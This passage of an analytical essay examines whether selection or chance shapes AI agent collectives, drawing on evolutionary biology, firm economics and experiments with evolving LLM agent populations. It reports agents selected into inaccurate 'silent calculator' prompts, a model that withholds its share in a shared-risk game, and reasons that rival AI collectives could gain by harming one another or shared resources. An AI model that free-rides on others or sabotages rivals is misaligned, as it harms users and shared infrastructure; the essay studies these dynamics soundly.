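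People may also copy traits that did not cause a group's success. A group might owe its wealth to fertile land, but its neighbours might adopt its rituals. Likewise, developers might imitate the way agents divide their work in the most popular AI product, even if customers chose it for its underlying model. The design would then spread quickly for a reason unrelated to its quality.

Copying also makes groups less independent as evidence. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem, after the Victorian scientist Francis Galton, who questioned comparisons between societies that might have borrowed a custom or inherited it from the same ancestors. If 20 prosperous societies share a marriage rule, but 19 of them copied both the rule and their farming methods from the first, they are closer to one successful trial of the rule than to 20.

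The earlier formula for products that depend on the same model gives a rough estimate of the effect. If every pair's fortunes have a correlation of 0.5, 20 equally large groups count as only 1.9 independent groups, and six count as 1.7. Adding more imitators therefore provides hardly any more evidence about whether a design works.

### Whether markets select better firms

Economists can compare thousands of firms, so they have better data on market selection than anthropologists have on group extinction. In *Market Selection, Reallocation, and Restructuring in the U.S. Retail Trade Sector in the 1990s*, Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and C. J. Krizan (2006) found that nearly all of the growth in retail productivity came from more productive new shops replacing less productive ones that closed.

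Much of this replacement took place inside firms, as chains closed some shops and opened others. A chain can give every new shop the same stock system, layout and training, so a new shop inherits far more from existing ones than a spin-off usually does from its parent company. The closest AI equivalent is a business that runs hundreds of agent teams, closes the weak ones and starts new teams from the best set of files. Selection among so many teams could be effective even if the business had only five rivals.

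Selection among whole firms appears weaker. In *Productivity, market selection, and corporate growth* (2015), Giovanni Dosi and colleagues studied manufacturers in the United States and Europe. They found that firms grew mainly when their own productivity improved, and that starting out more productive than rivals mattered less. If markets worked like Wade's experiment, the most productive firms would steadily expand at the expense of the rest.

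The link has also weakened over time in the United States. Ryan Decker, John Haltiwanger and colleagues (2020), in *Changing Business Dynamism and Productivity*, asked why American workers were moving between businesses less than they used to. Changes in productivity had come to vary more between businesses, which should have led more workers to move. But businesses had become less responsive to these changes, so a given rise in productivity led to less hiring than before. Selection among firms can therefore weaken from one decade to the next, even where competition has been strong.

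None of these studies concerns a market of six firms, where chance could easily hide or reverse such a weak relationship between productivity and growth.

Long runs of success are not a reliable sign of quality either. If each firm had an even chance of beating the industry average in any year, regardless of its past results, about one firm in 1,000 would beat it ten years in a row. But a firm's past usually affects its present. Suppose each firm starts at the industry average and moves one equal step up or down at random each year relative to that average. About 123 firms in 1,000 would then finish all ten years above average, although none was better managed than the others.

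Andrew Henderson, Michael Raynor and Mumtaz Ahmed (2012), in *How long must a firm be great to rule out chance?*, made a more realistic version of this comparison. They calculated how often American public companies would have long runs of high performance by luck, given how companies typically move up and down the rankings from year to year. They found many more outstanding companies than luck predicted, so lasting differences between firms exist. However, luck could explain the records of many companies celebrated in popular management books.

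The same caution applies to rankings of AI products. Claude Code's share of marked pull requests in one week depends heavily on its share the week before, because customers who have set up a tool tend to keep using it. Fifty weeks in first place should therefore be counted as far fewer than fifty independent wins.

### Comparing the cases

The table includes the cases with the clearest figures, along with the frontier AI products.

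| Case | Groups | Time or generations | Strength of selection | Inheritance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wade's beetles | 48 per treatment | 9 rounds | Very strong; about 4 large populations could found the next 48 | Each new population came from one parent | 178 adults in the high treatment, 20 in the low |
| Muir's hens | Caged families | Generations 2 to 6 | Strong; the breeder kept or rejected whole families | Genetic, within families | Mortality fell from 68% to 8.8% |
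| Pollutant-eating bacteria | 29 | 18 rounds | Moderate; the best 10 guided the next 29 | Researchers rebuilt similar mixtures | The best community improved, mostly through new combinations |
| New Guinea societies | About 8 to 26 per region | Records of 10 to 50 years | 8% to 31% of groups ended per 25 years, not always because of their customs | Groups divided, and members kept most customs | One custom would need at least 500 to 1,000 years |
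| American shops | Many thousands | The 1990s | Strong; productive shops replaced weak ones | High within chains | Replacement produced nearly all productivity growth |
| Frontier AI products | 6 | 0 to 0.15 collective generations a year | Unknown for team design | Potentially accurate, but developers keep changing the product | Too little replacement to measure a response |

The number of groups alone does not predict the result. Muir's hens changed greatly in four generations, while a New Guinea region with about as many groups as a small breeding experiment would have needed centuries. The breeders replaced groups quickly and chose survivors by the trait they wanted to change. In New Guinea, groups were replaced slowly, and many things besides a particular custom could decide a war.

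A developer's internal search for better agent teams is therefore much closer to the beetle and hen experiments than market competition among six products is, because the developer controls which designs survive. With nine designs and a reliable test, a few rounds of selection could produce a clear change.

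## Experiments with populations of language-model agents

Researchers have begun to run selection experiments on language-model agents, which they can copy and replace much faster than beetles or hens. Most of these experiments select single agents and show how quickly selection can change a small population of prompts, but teams might respond differently. In a few other studies, researchers put agents into groups to test whether competition makes them more or less cooperative.

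### A market of twenty agents

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) set up populations of 20 agents that answered arithmetic questions for money. The agents all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before each task. In each of 25 rounds, all 20 agents got the same problem, which was to multiply two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtract one product from the other.

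Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 per round for submitting any answer, right or wrong. In the accuracy market, agents were fined 500 for each wrong answer. In the token market, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid one unit for every token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt and left the population. To replace it, Pilgrim and colleagues picked a parent at random from the five most profitable survivors and had Claude write an altered version of the parent's prompt.

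Pilgrim and colleagues did not tell the agents what the market rewarded or that they could go bankrupt. The agents had no memory and received no feedback, and the model that rewrote the prompts had no information about the payments. Apart from any tendencies in the model's rewriting, adaptation could therefore come only from which prompts survived and which ones the researchers copied.

A third condition, with no payments or bankruptcies, measured those habits. In each round, Pilgrim and colleagues removed two agents at random and randomly chose the parents of their replacements. They ran each condition ten times. The table gives averages, with turnover calculated as replacements per round, times 25 rounds, divided by 20 agents.

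| Condition | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round | Replacements per round | Population turnovers | Founding lineages left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37%, 94% | 312, 443 | 0.74 | 0.9 | 5.1 |
| Token market | 37%, 10% | 309, 160 | 1.99 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| Neutral | 38%, 67% | 310, 383 | 2 | 2.5 | 6.7 |

The agents changed in opposite directions in the two markets. They were more accurate at the end of every accuracy run than at the end of any token run. If the payment rule had made no difference, two sets of ten runs would show no overlap in final accuracy about once in 92,000 attempts.

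The collapse in accuracy is more surprising, because the token market did not reward wrong answers. But writing out the steps helps a language model calculate, so agents that wrote more tended to get more sums right (the correlation was 0.82). By removing agents that wrote a lot, the market also removed the ones that could do the arithmetic. Prompts near the end of the token runs included phrases such as "You are a silent calculator", while those in the accuracy market included instructions to work step by step and check calculations.

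A similar side effect could occur in teams. If customers chose agent teams mainly for their low price, the teams that survived might be those whose agents used the fewest tokens to check one another's work, even though no customer wanted less checking.

### How much of the change was selection

Accuracy also rose in the neutral runs, from 38% to 67%, though the rise was not statistically significant after Pilgrim and colleagues corrected for the number of tests they ran. Drift within one run has no preferred direction, so it should mostly cancel out when averaged over ten runs. The average rise of 29 percentage points therefore suggests that Claude tended to make prompts more elaborate when it rewrote them, although ten runs are too few to be sure.

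Without adjusting for the number of replacements, this bias could account for half of the 57-point rise in the accuracy market. That is probably an overestimate, because the neutral runs had far more replacements and so more opportunities for the bias to have an effect. If the effect is proportional to the number of replacements, the bias would account for only about 11 points. Either way, the accuracy market finished significantly above the neutral runs, at 94% against 67%. Its token use did not rise significantly more than in the neutral runs, so Pilgrim and colleagues attribute three of the four market changes to selection.

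The clearest evidence comes from the token market, where selection made answers shorter and less accurate even though any bias pushed towards longer and more accurate ones.

### Why so few turnovers were enough

The accuracy market replaced less than one full population, and the token market replaced about two and a half. Each had 20 competitors, fewer than half as many as the 47 available coding agents. Three features of the experiment made a large response possible despite the shortage of generations, which is Yudkowsky's objection.

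First, useful variation existed from the start. The founders were 20 different rewrites of one short prompt, and some already led the model to work through the problem, so selection did not have to build that behaviour in small steps.

Second, agents with bad prompts went bankrupt quickly. In the accuracy market, an agent that always answered wrongly lost 400 units a round and went bankrupt in the third round. An agent that was always right gained 100 units a round, and an agent had to be right 80% of the time to break even. In the token market, an agent that wrote 310 tokens per answer lost 210 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth round.

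Third, all the replacements came from successful prompts. Suppose seven of the 20 founders in the accuracy market are always right and 13 are always wrong. All 13 go bankrupt in the third round. If their replacements are exact copies of accurate agents, accuracy rises from 35% to 100% after 0.65 of a turnover. The actual market took somewhat more turnover because its agents were less consistent and the copies were less exact.

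This is the kind of change Bostrom described in his reply to Yudkowsky, where selection quickly spreads something simple that already exists. The accuracy market had so few replacements because hardly any agents went bankrupt once accurate ones filled the population. Bankruptcies never became rare in the token market, because agents needed to write fewer than 100 tokens to break even and were still averaging 160 at the end.

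A population of six might have managed the same change, but a small population is a much greater handicap when the useful trait is rare. If 37% of possible founders were accurate, the chance of having no accurate founder would be 6% with six founders and about 1 in 10,000 with 20. If only 5% were accurate, those chances would be 74% and 36%.

AI products replace one another much more slowly. At the highest estimate of 0.15 collective generations a year, the frontier products would take about six years to match the accuracy market's turnover and about 17 years to match the token market's.

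### What the surviving lineages show

Each run began with 20 founders, and Pilgrim and colleagues could trace every later agent back to one of them. In the neutral runs, an average of 6.7 founding lineages survived, so chance alone eliminated about two-thirds of the original 20. Someone who saw only the family tree might have thought that the lost lineages were worse.

The token market had about the same turnover as the neutral runs but kept only 1.3 lineages. In eight of its ten runs, the whole final population descended from one founder, which never happened in the neutral runs. Because turnover was so similar, most of this difference must come from how the market chose survivors and parents. The market picked each new agent's parent at random from the top five, so which of several good lineages took over could still depend on luck, and the winning founder was not necessarily the best of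 the 20.

The accuracy market's 5.1 surviving lineages are not directly comparable to the neutral figure of 6.7 because the accuracy market had far fewer replacements. If its 18 or 19 replacements per run had been random and evenly spread, about ten lineages would have survived. The survival of five also shows that selection can change a trait greatly without one lineage taking over. Several founders had prompts that produced accurate answers, and nothing in the market favored one of them over the others.

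The units in all of these runs were single agents, which did not talk to one another, divide up work or belong to teams. Each agent inherited only its prompt. An experiment on collectives would have to bankrupt whole teams and copy all of a team's roles and rules at once. Teams might then be copied less faithfully than single agents, because a small change to one role could disrupt the others.

Pilgrim and colleagues also used a pilot to adjust the population size, the number of rounds and the instruction for rewriting prompts. They showed, as they intended, that agents can evolve in a market. Their choice of 20 agents and 25 rounds is weak evidence of the smallest population that would respond, or of how often an untuned market would produce such a result.

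### An earlier experiment without a neutral condition

The neutral runs fill a gap in an earlier experiment. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had 12 agents play a game in which one agent gives away some of its resources and another receives twice that amount. Everyone does well if everyone gives, but each agent does better by keeping its resources while the others give. Agents never met the same partner twice but could see how generous a partner had recently been.

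Vallinder and Hughes ran their experiment five times with each of three models. Each run lasted ten generations, or four and a half turnovers of the population. After a generation had played 12 rounds, the six richest agents survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies as advice and wrote their own. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became more cooperative on average. GPT-4o groups became slightly less cooperative in all five runs, and Gemini 1.5 Flash groups showed no reliable trend.

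Claude's improvement might be due to selection, since groups that reward generous members could help them to survive, or to a tendency in Claude to revise any strategy towards generosity. The second explanation would fit the best Claude run, in which new agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read. In the best GPT-4o run, new agents were often less generous. Such a tendency would have raised cooperation even if Vallinder and Hughes had chosen the survivors at random, and they acknowledge that they cannot rule it out. In Price's equation, that part of the change belongs in the term for differences between parents and offspring.

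The evidence for selection itself is weak. In the best Claude run, selection favoured more generous agents in six generations, about as many as expected by chance.

The experiment may also illustrate contingency, since cooperation grew in three of the five Claude runs and failed in two. Average donations in the first generation were 50%, 53% and 54% in the successful runs and 44% and 47% in the others. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a group needs some minimum of early generosity, or its agents will end up giving almost nothing. Five runs are too few to establish such a threshold. Even if early generosity had no effect, the two failed runs would have had the two lowest starting averages one time in ten by chance.

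Later experiments have also found lasting cooperation. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a bias towards cooperation persists in populations of 12 under the Moran process. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies* followed 50 GPT-4o agents for 100 generations, with strategies written in English, French and Hindi. Cooperation lasted in all three languages, although its stability depended heavily on who interacted with whom. These results show that selection did not destroy cooperation, but they are weaker evidence that selection favoured it, since models that start out cooperative may keep writing cooperative strategies.

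### Selection with agents in groups

Researchers can put agents into groups to test whether good groups can protect cooperative members from selfish ones. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated 512 users who each had an AI assistant. Each user chose one of three models and told it to be either "collective", putting the group first, or "selfish". The model described a strategy in words and then turned it into a program, so the simulation could run thousands of games without calling the model again.

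In each generation, the assistants played in random groups of either four or 64. Each user then compared results with one other user and was more likely to copy the other user's model and instruction if that user had done better. Willis and colleagues ran the simulation 100 times for each game and group size, for 2,000 generations each time. The table gives the share of users with collective instructions at the end and the population's total benefit, scaled from the worst possible outcome (0%) to the best (100%).

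| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Benefit achieved, groups of 4 | Benefit achieved, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying into a shared fund | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Preventing a shared disaster | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Harvesting a shared resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Willis and colleagues conclude that group selection partly rescued cooperation in groups of four in two of the games, the shared fund and the shared resource. Small random groups differ from one another much more than large ones. If half of all users are collective, on average one in 16 groups of four consists entirely of collective users, and such a group can do so well that others copy its members. For a group of 64, the chance of being entirely collective is about 1 in 18 billion billion.

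Group size also changed how much an assistant lost by contributing. In the shared-fund game, contributions double in value and the group splits the total equally, so a contributor gets back half of its own contribution in a group of four but only 3% in a group of 64. Even in random groups of four, an assistant that always contributed would earn less on average than one that never did. Much of the surviving cooperation therefore probably depended on assistants that contributed only when enough others had done so in the previous round.

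The number of groups also differed, since 512 users make 128 groups of four but only eight groups of 64. The experiment cannot show which of these differences mattered most. Willis and colleagues found that changing the strength of selection altered the results, although larger groups were still riskier.

This was multilevel selection of the first kind. Unlike Wade's beetle populations, the groups broke up after playing and left no descendant groups.

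Luis Celiktemel and colleagues (2026) compared individual and group selection using evolving prompts. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes how prompts collapsed into defection under individual selection but stayed prosocial under group selection. In Wade's beetles, selection among groups similarly prevented a decline that happened without it. A developer who scores whole teams might likewise preserve a model's existing helpful behaviour without making the model more helpful.

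### When harming a rival pays

In a small population, selection can favour behaviour that harms everyone, including those who engage in it. The economist Mark Schaffer explained in 1988 that this happens because selection depends on how well a competitor does compared with the others. A competitor can get ahead either by doing better itself or by making a rival do worse, but the second way works only in a small population, because one competitor can hardly affect the average of a very large one.

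Suppose there are N competitors, and one of them can pay a cost c to reduce a single rival's payoff by h. The average payoff of its N − 1 rivals falls by h/(N − 1), so its standing relative to them changes by:

h/(N − 1) − c

The harm improves its standing only if h is more than N − 1 times c.

With two competitors, an attacker gains relative to its rival whenever the harm it inflicts exceeds its own loss. If it gives up 1 unit to make the other lose 3, it gains 2 relative to that rival. With ten competitors, the same attack lowers the rivals' average by only 3/9, or 0.33, so the attacker loses 0.67 relative to that average. To come out ahead, it would have to inflict more than 9 units of harm for each unit it gives up. The eight bystanders lose nothing, and each gains 4/9, or 0.44, relative to the average of its own rivals, which include both the victim and the attacker.

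Harming one rival therefore quickly stops being worthwhile as the number of competitors grows. But if an action reduces every rival's payoff by h, their average falls by h however many there are, so the action improves the actor's standing whenever h exceeds c. Damaging something that all competitors share can have this effect even in a large population, provided that nobody escapes the damage.

### Six agents or thirty

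Huynh and colleagues found a similar effect of population size with five commercial models. In their game, six players start with 40 units each and pay 0, 2 or 4 units into a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the total reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. If it falls short, there is a risk that everyone loses everything. The fair share is 20 units per player, or 2 per round.

Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite almost always contributed exactly its fair share of 2 units per round. Qwen3-235B usually contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last. When the pool was 12 units short before the final round, so that six fair shares would just complete it, Qwen contributed nothing 92% of the time, compared with 0.1% for Gemini. A single Qwen player among five Gemini players caused the group to miss the target in 19 of 30 games.

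Qwen still did better than the other players in its games. Everyone in a game faces the same pool and the same risk, so whoever contributes least has the highest expected payoff, as long as disaster is not certain. Whether this helps a model spread depends on whether selection compares it with players in other games.

In a simplified calculation, each player starts with 40 units. One newcomer pays 18 and its five partners pay 20 each, so the pool stops at 118. The newcomer has 22 left and its partners have 20 each. If the risk of disaster is 90%, their expected payoffs are 2.2 and 2. In a population of six, these are the only players, so the newcomer is ahead. In a population of seven, with six chosen at random for each game, each rival sometimes plays without the newcomer and then keeps 20. The rivals' average expected payoff is therefore (5/6) × 2 + (1/6) × 20 = 5, which is 2.8 more than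 the newcomer's.

| Risk of disaster | Newcomer's lead with 6 players | With 7 players | With 30 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +1.8 | +1.5 | +0.1 |
| 50% | +1.0 | −0.7 | −7.3 |
| 90% | +0.2 | −2.8 | −14.7 |

Huynh and colleagues made a much fuller calculation, using payoffs from real games between every pair of models. They assumed that agents tend to copy agents with higher payoffs and that new models rarely enter. They then calculated how much of the time each model would make up the whole population. Five equally successful models would each do so 20% of the time.

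In a population of six, Qwen's share was 89% at a risk of 10%, 66% at a risk of 50% and 47% at a risk of 90%. Selection made the groups worse off. At the highest risk, they reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% for a model picked at random. In a population of 30, Gemini's share was almost 100% at the two higher risks, and its groups always reached the target. Qwen still had the largest share at the lowest risk. The switch from Qwen to Gemini came at a population of eight when the risk was 50% and seven when it was 90%, close to the pattern in the simplified calculation.

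The winners stayed the same when Huynh and colleagues made selection stronger or increased the larger population to 60 or 120. When they resampled the games 1,000 times, the original winner stayed ahead in at least 90% of the samples. Weak selection changed the result for the small population, where no model had more than 34% and GPT-5.6 Luna led at the two higher risks. Gemini still led in the larger population at those risks. Removing one of the five models could also change the winner.

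The data come from one type of game with one main prompt, usually played only ten times per combination of models and risk. Qwen's tendency to skip the last round also varied a lot when Huynh and colleagues reworded the prompt. The result is good evidence that population size can reverse what selection favours, but it does not establish that Qwen would win in other small populations.

Willis and colleagues' finding that small groups cooperate more does not contradict Huynh and colleagues' result. Willis and colleagues varied group size within a population of 512 users, while Huynh and colleagues kept groups at six and varied population size. Small groups can help cooperation when there are many of them, but when one small group is the whole population, whoever gives least does best.

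### Would a few rival AI collectives harm one another?

Schaffer's argument applies to any competitors that gain successors by doing better than the others, so it could apply to AI collectives. OpenAI's plan to remove its models from Cursor resembles the case he describes. Removing them would cost OpenAI some income from Cursor's customers, but it would also make a rival coding product less useful. OpenAI may have had other reasons, and the plan was a decision by people rather than a trait that had spread by selection. If companies that made such decisions survived more often and others copied them, selection could make the practice more common.

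Muse and Dots compete mainly with each other, so either could benefit from harming the other even if doing so harmed itself nearly as much. In a market of 47 equally matched coding agents, an agent would benefit from harming one rival only if the rival's loss were more than 46 times its own.

The most important factor is whom successors copy. If the next developer of a personal assistant considers only Muse and Dots, a product only has to be ahead of one rival. If the developer considers all six frontier products, harming one of the five others helps a product only if that rival loses more than five times what the product itself loses. Public comparisons across many products could therefore make harmful designs less successful, as a larger population did in Huynh and colleagues' calculations.

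Damage to shared resources is harder to prevent by widening the comparison. Willis and colleagues mention that AI crawlers, which collect training data, overloaded small code-hosting websites and accidentally knocked some offline. If every coding product depended on the same site, a team that used it heavily could stay ahead of more restrained teams even as the site slowed down for all of them. A product that used another site would escape the damage, and customers could see that the heavy users were doing badly by comparison.

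The argument is weaker for AI products than for agents in a game because the models fix the number of competitors, so one competitor's loss always leaves room for another. In practice, customers can stop using AI teams altogether. If two assistants spoil each other's bookings until people go back to making their own, the one that is slightly ahead may still have fewer customers than before, and nobody may want to copy it.

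The other assumption is that selection is strong enough to matter. Having few competing groups makes it worthwhile to harm a rival, but it also makes the outcome depend more on chance. In a Moran process with two groups, a design that gains a 10% advantage by harming its rival wins only 52% of the time.

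## How selection could be told from chance in a single history

Pilgrim and colleagues could run their market of agents ten times under each payment rule and compare the results with runs in which they picked survivors at random. The market for AI products runs only once, so if one way of organising agents becomes universal, nobody can check whether it would happen again.

Biologists who study wild populations also have trouble telling selection from chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a long dispute, lively by the 1950s, about the land snail *Cepaea nemoralis*, whose shells can be pink, brown or yellow, with different colours predominating in different places. Where yellow is common, yellow snails might be better hidden from predators, or the first snails to arrive might have happened to be yellow. The question is hard to settle partly because biologists and philosophers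 disagree about what drift is.

### Two accounts of drift

Textbooks differ on whether "drift" refers to a cause or to its effect. In *Drift*, Plutynski quotes one that treats it as the result of random sampling, another that calls it a force removing variation, and a third that calls it a process of change.

John Beatty uses the term parent sampling for the process that determines which organisms become parents and how many offspring each has. If physical differences between the organisms affect who becomes a parent, the sampling is discriminate, and biologists generally call it selection. Otherwise it is indiscriminate, and Beatty calls it drift. Roberta Millstein builds on this distinction by defining drift by its causes. She treats it as a process, separate from the outcomes it tends to produce, such as the loss of a variant.

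The rival account, from the philosophers Denis Walsh, Tim Lewens and André Ariew, defines drift by its outcome. On their view, drift is any difference between what happened and what would be expected from the fitnesses in the population, whatever process produced it.

The two accounts can disagree about the same events. Suppose three AI products use one team design, three use an equally good one, and a funding crisis closes one product of each kind. This is drift on Beatty and Millstein's account, because the closures had nothing to do with design. There was no drift on the statistical account, because the split stayed even, as predicted. Now suppose one design is better and customers choose on quality, but the better design narrowly loses several contests and disappears. Millstein would call this selection with an unlikely result, but it counts as drift on the statistical account.

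Brandon (2005), in *The difference between selection and drift*, objects that Millstein's definition leaves most real biological cases uncategorised. He thinks selection and drift are the same process of sampling, and that purely indiscriminate sampling is rare. But discriminate and indiscriminate sampling can occur together. Maxime Lamotte, who studied more than 900 populations of *Cepaea* snails, accepted that camouflage gave some colours an advantage, but also thought that chance differences among the founders of new populations mattered a great deal.

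For AI products, an observer who uses the statistical account needs to know how well each design should have done, whereas one who uses Millstein's account needs to know why each product closed or was copied.

### Whether drift can "dominate" selection

Biologists often say that drift dominates selection when Ns, the population size multiplied by the advantage, is far below some threshold, and that selection dominates when Ns is far above it. Proposed thresholds include 1/4, 1/2 and 1. Hayley Clatterbuck, Elliott Sober and Richard Lewontin argued in 2013 that neither drift nor selection ever dominates the other.

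As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises their argument, N and s together determine the possible outcomes and the probability of each. Changing either number changes those probabilities, and which change has the larger effect depends on the sizes chosen. In the Moran process, for example, a design with a 10% advantage wins 57% of the time from an even split among six groups. Increasing the number of groups to 20 raises this to 72%. With six groups, increasing the advantage to 20% raises it only to 63%, but a 50% advantage raises it to 77%. No rule determines how much extra advantage is equivalent to 14 extra groups, so the comparison does not show which cause is stronger.

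Clatterbuck, Sober and Lewontin compare asking whether selection or drift dominated to asking whether a fair coin came up heads four times in ten because it was fair or because someone tossed it ten times. They also reject the idea that selection dominates when the better type spreads and drift dominates when it does not. In 100 identical markets, each with six groups, a design with a 10% advantage would win about 57 times and lose about 43, even though the same causes were at work in every market.

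Robert Brandon and Lenore Fleming replied in 2014 that this argument analyses concepts rather than reporting a discovery about nature, and that it treats drift sometimes as a process and sometimes as an outcome. They pointed to studies in which biologists do compare drift with selection, using methods other than a simple threshold for Ns. But Brandon and Fleming describe drift as a predictable result of sampling, which makes it unclear how drift could "override" the result of selection.

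Most claims about small numbers of groups survive the argument because they are about probabilities. A better design is still more likely to win from an even split when more groups compete, and reruns of a small market would still differ more from one another. The rule of thumb about Ns also holds if it means only that, when Ns is well above 1, a better design is much more likely to spread than one that is only as good as its rivals. But the argument undermines claims that a particular product owes its success mostly to drift, or that chance accounts for 80% of a market's history.

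### Flies with few founders and many

Theodosius Dobzhansky and Olga Pavlovsky showed in 1957 how the number of founders affects the spread of outcomes. They crossed fruit flies from different places and followed two versions of one chromosome, which carry their genes in different arrangements. Bourrat (2018), in *Natural Selection and Drift as Individual-Level Causes of Evolution*, describes the design:

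- Each version started at 50% in every population.
- Some populations began with 20 flies and others with 4,000.
- All the populations then grew to similar sizes, between about 1,000 and 4,000 adults.

Selection acted on the two versions in every population, but their final proportions varied more among the populations that began with 20 flies, even though those populations were small only at the start.

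Dobzhansky and Pavlovsky explained this by the flies' other genes, which affect how well each version of the chromosome does. Chance affected which variants of those genes the founders carried, and this changed what selection later favoured. Suppose half the copies of one such gene in the original stock are a particular variant. Twenty flies have 40 copies, so the variant's share among the founders will typically be about 8 percentage points away from one half. With 4,000 flies, the typical difference is about 0.6 points.

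Reisman and Forber (2005), in *Manipulation and the Causes of Evolution*, use Dobzhansky and Pavlovsky's experiment to argue that drift is a real cause. They reason that if a controlled change in one thing systematically changes another, the first is a cause of the second. They defended this argument against further objections in *Can There Be Stochastic Evolutionary Causes?* (2007). One difficulty is that the experiment changed the number of founders, and population size is not itself a sampling process.

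Bourrat thinks the number of founders mattered only because it affected the mix of other genes. He argues that if the flies had differed genetically only in their chromosome versions, starting with 20 or 4,000 would have made no difference to this founder effect. A later experiment by Dobzhansky and Spassky supports his view. They started ten populations with 20 flies each. In five populations, the founders descended from a single couple, and in the other five, they had ancestors from different places. The first five populations ended up much more alike than the other five, although all ten had the same number of founders. Bourrat accepts that the number would still matter if reproduction itself were truly random.

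Researchers could copy this design with AI collectives by starting some simulated markets with five teams and others with 500, all drawn from the same varied pool, and letting every market grow to 500. If the final designs differed more among the markets that started with five teams, accidents at the start would have had lasting effects. The real market is like a single cage of flies. A cage with 20 founders can end at the same proportions as one with 4,000, so no one can tell from its final state how much chance was involved.

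### Comparison with random survival

With only six products, comparing the outcome with a neutral baseline, in which survivors are a random sample, is a weak test of selection. If two designs start with three products each, one eventually takes over even if neither is better. Correctly predicting the winner in advance can at most double the odds that the design had an advantage, because the prediction would be right half the time by chance. A design with a 10% advantage would win 57% of the time, so a correct prediction raises the odds of that advantage over none by a factor of only 1.14. A takeover by a design that starts in one of 100 collectives is much stronger evidence. It would happen 9% of the time with a 10% advantage and 1% of the time without one, so it raises the odds by a factor of nine.

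A dispute about the scarlet tiger moth shows what data the test needs. R. A. Fisher and E. B. Ford chose this species because its populations were small, which should have favoured drift. In 1947 they argued that its gene frequencies changed too much between generations for drift to explain, and that the changes were no larger in small populations than in large ones. Sewall Wright replied that they had no population counts for the years with the significant changes, and that drift could have been strong enough if the moths had been scarce in those years. He added that ruling out drift would not prove selection, because migration could also change the frequencies.

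For AI collectives, the test therefore needs a count of competitors in each period, including small products that failed early, and a record of which earlier design each new one copied. It also needs an estimate of how designs change when nobody selects them, as in the neutral runs of Pilgrim and colleagues. Even then, a mismatch between the history and this neutral baseline might mean only that the baseline was wrong. When data on wild fruit flies contradicted a prediction of the neutral theory, which attributes most molecular change to drift, the biologist Jack King answered that many of the model's other assumptions could have caused the mismatch.

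### Repeated outcomes in separate markets

If the same design wins in several markets that do not influence one another, chance becomes a less likely explanation. The number of markets needed depends on the size of the advantage. Suppose each market has six products, evenly split at the start, and the test may give a false alarm at most one time in 20. Eight markets would give nearly an 80% chance of detecting a twofold advantage. Detecting a 10% advantage as reliably would take about 300 markets.

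Comparing markets can also help tell selection from chance. Lamotte found that small snail populations varied more from one another than large ones did, as drift predicts. Specialised AI markets with two or three products could likewise be compared with broader ones that have dozens. If chance matters, the winning designs should differ more among the small markets.

Populations with identical ancestors and environments can still evolve differently. In a study included in *Tempo and Mode in Evolution* (1995), Richard Lenski and Michael Travisano followed 12 such populations of bacteria for 10,000 generations and found that their trajectories differed.

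Whether an outcome repeats can also depend on the trait measured. *Laboratory Selection Quickly Erases Historical Differentiation* followed fruit flies from Portugal, France and the Netherlands, with three replicate populations from each place, and found that selection in the laboratory soon removed the differences between them. But *Predictable phenotypic, but not karyotypic, evolution of populations with contrasting initial history* found that the flies' physical traits evolved predictably and their chromosome arrangements did not. AI markets might likewise all produce cheap, accurate teams but differ in how those teams divide their work. The observer should therefore choose the trait before looking at the results, because a search afterwards will almost certainly find some similarity.

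Fully separate AI markets may be hard to find. Products for Chinese and American customers, or for hospitals and law firms, have different buyers, but their makers can read the same published designs and use the same models. The test therefore needs records of what each maker could have seen, as well as the outcome in each market.

### A lasting link between design and success

Selection should also make a trait correlate with the number of successors, generation after generation. To test this, an observer would record each collective's design in every generation and how many later collectives copied it, then check that the copies resembled the originals. A correlation that lasts several generations is harder to attribute to chance than one that appears in a single generation.

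If a trait has a correlation of 0.2 with success, an observer needs about 150 independent records for an 80% chance of detecting the correlation, again with one false alarm in 20. Six frontier products would take about 25 generations to supply that many, or 170 years at the highest estimate of their turnover. The 47 coding agents would take a little over three generations, or about 13 years if a quarter of them are replaced each year. Customers' instruction files are a more promising source, with thousands in public code repositories. The saved history there shows when each file changed, but not always where its author found the idea.

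A team design can have a lasting link with success without contributing to it. The biologist John Gillespie pointed out that a gene variant with no effect can spread because it happens to sit near an advantageous one on the same chromosome, which he called genetic draft. A team design could spread in the same way if it happened to come with the best model, and the link would last as long as new products kept copying both. Gillespie argued that draft depends less on population size than drift does, so having more products might not solve the problem. An observer would need to find products that combine the same design with different models, and different designs with the same model.

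### Experiments that change the design

A company can separate a design's effect from the effects of whatever usually accompanies it by assigning designs at random. Suppose it splits similar jobs evenly at random between teams with a separate reviewer and teams without one, all running on the same model. If the reviewer raises the success rate from 70% to 75%, about 1,250 jobs with each design would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A large company could run that many jobs in a day.

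This would show that the reviewer helps, but not that it spread because it helps. Customers may not notice the improvement, or may care more about price. The company would also need to measure whether customers who received the better design were more likely to stay and whether other users were more likely to copy it.

A reviewer's value depends on how many mistakes the model makes, so researchers testing an explanation of past events would need access to the models of that time, including ones that developers have since retired.

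Experiments can also vary the role of chance. Clatterbuck suggested in 2015 that researchers could intervene on drift by making it possible for some individuals to have far more offspring than usual. The operator of a template library could do something similar by placing a randomly chosen template at the top of the menu each week and counting how many customers copied it.

### Five products with the same structure

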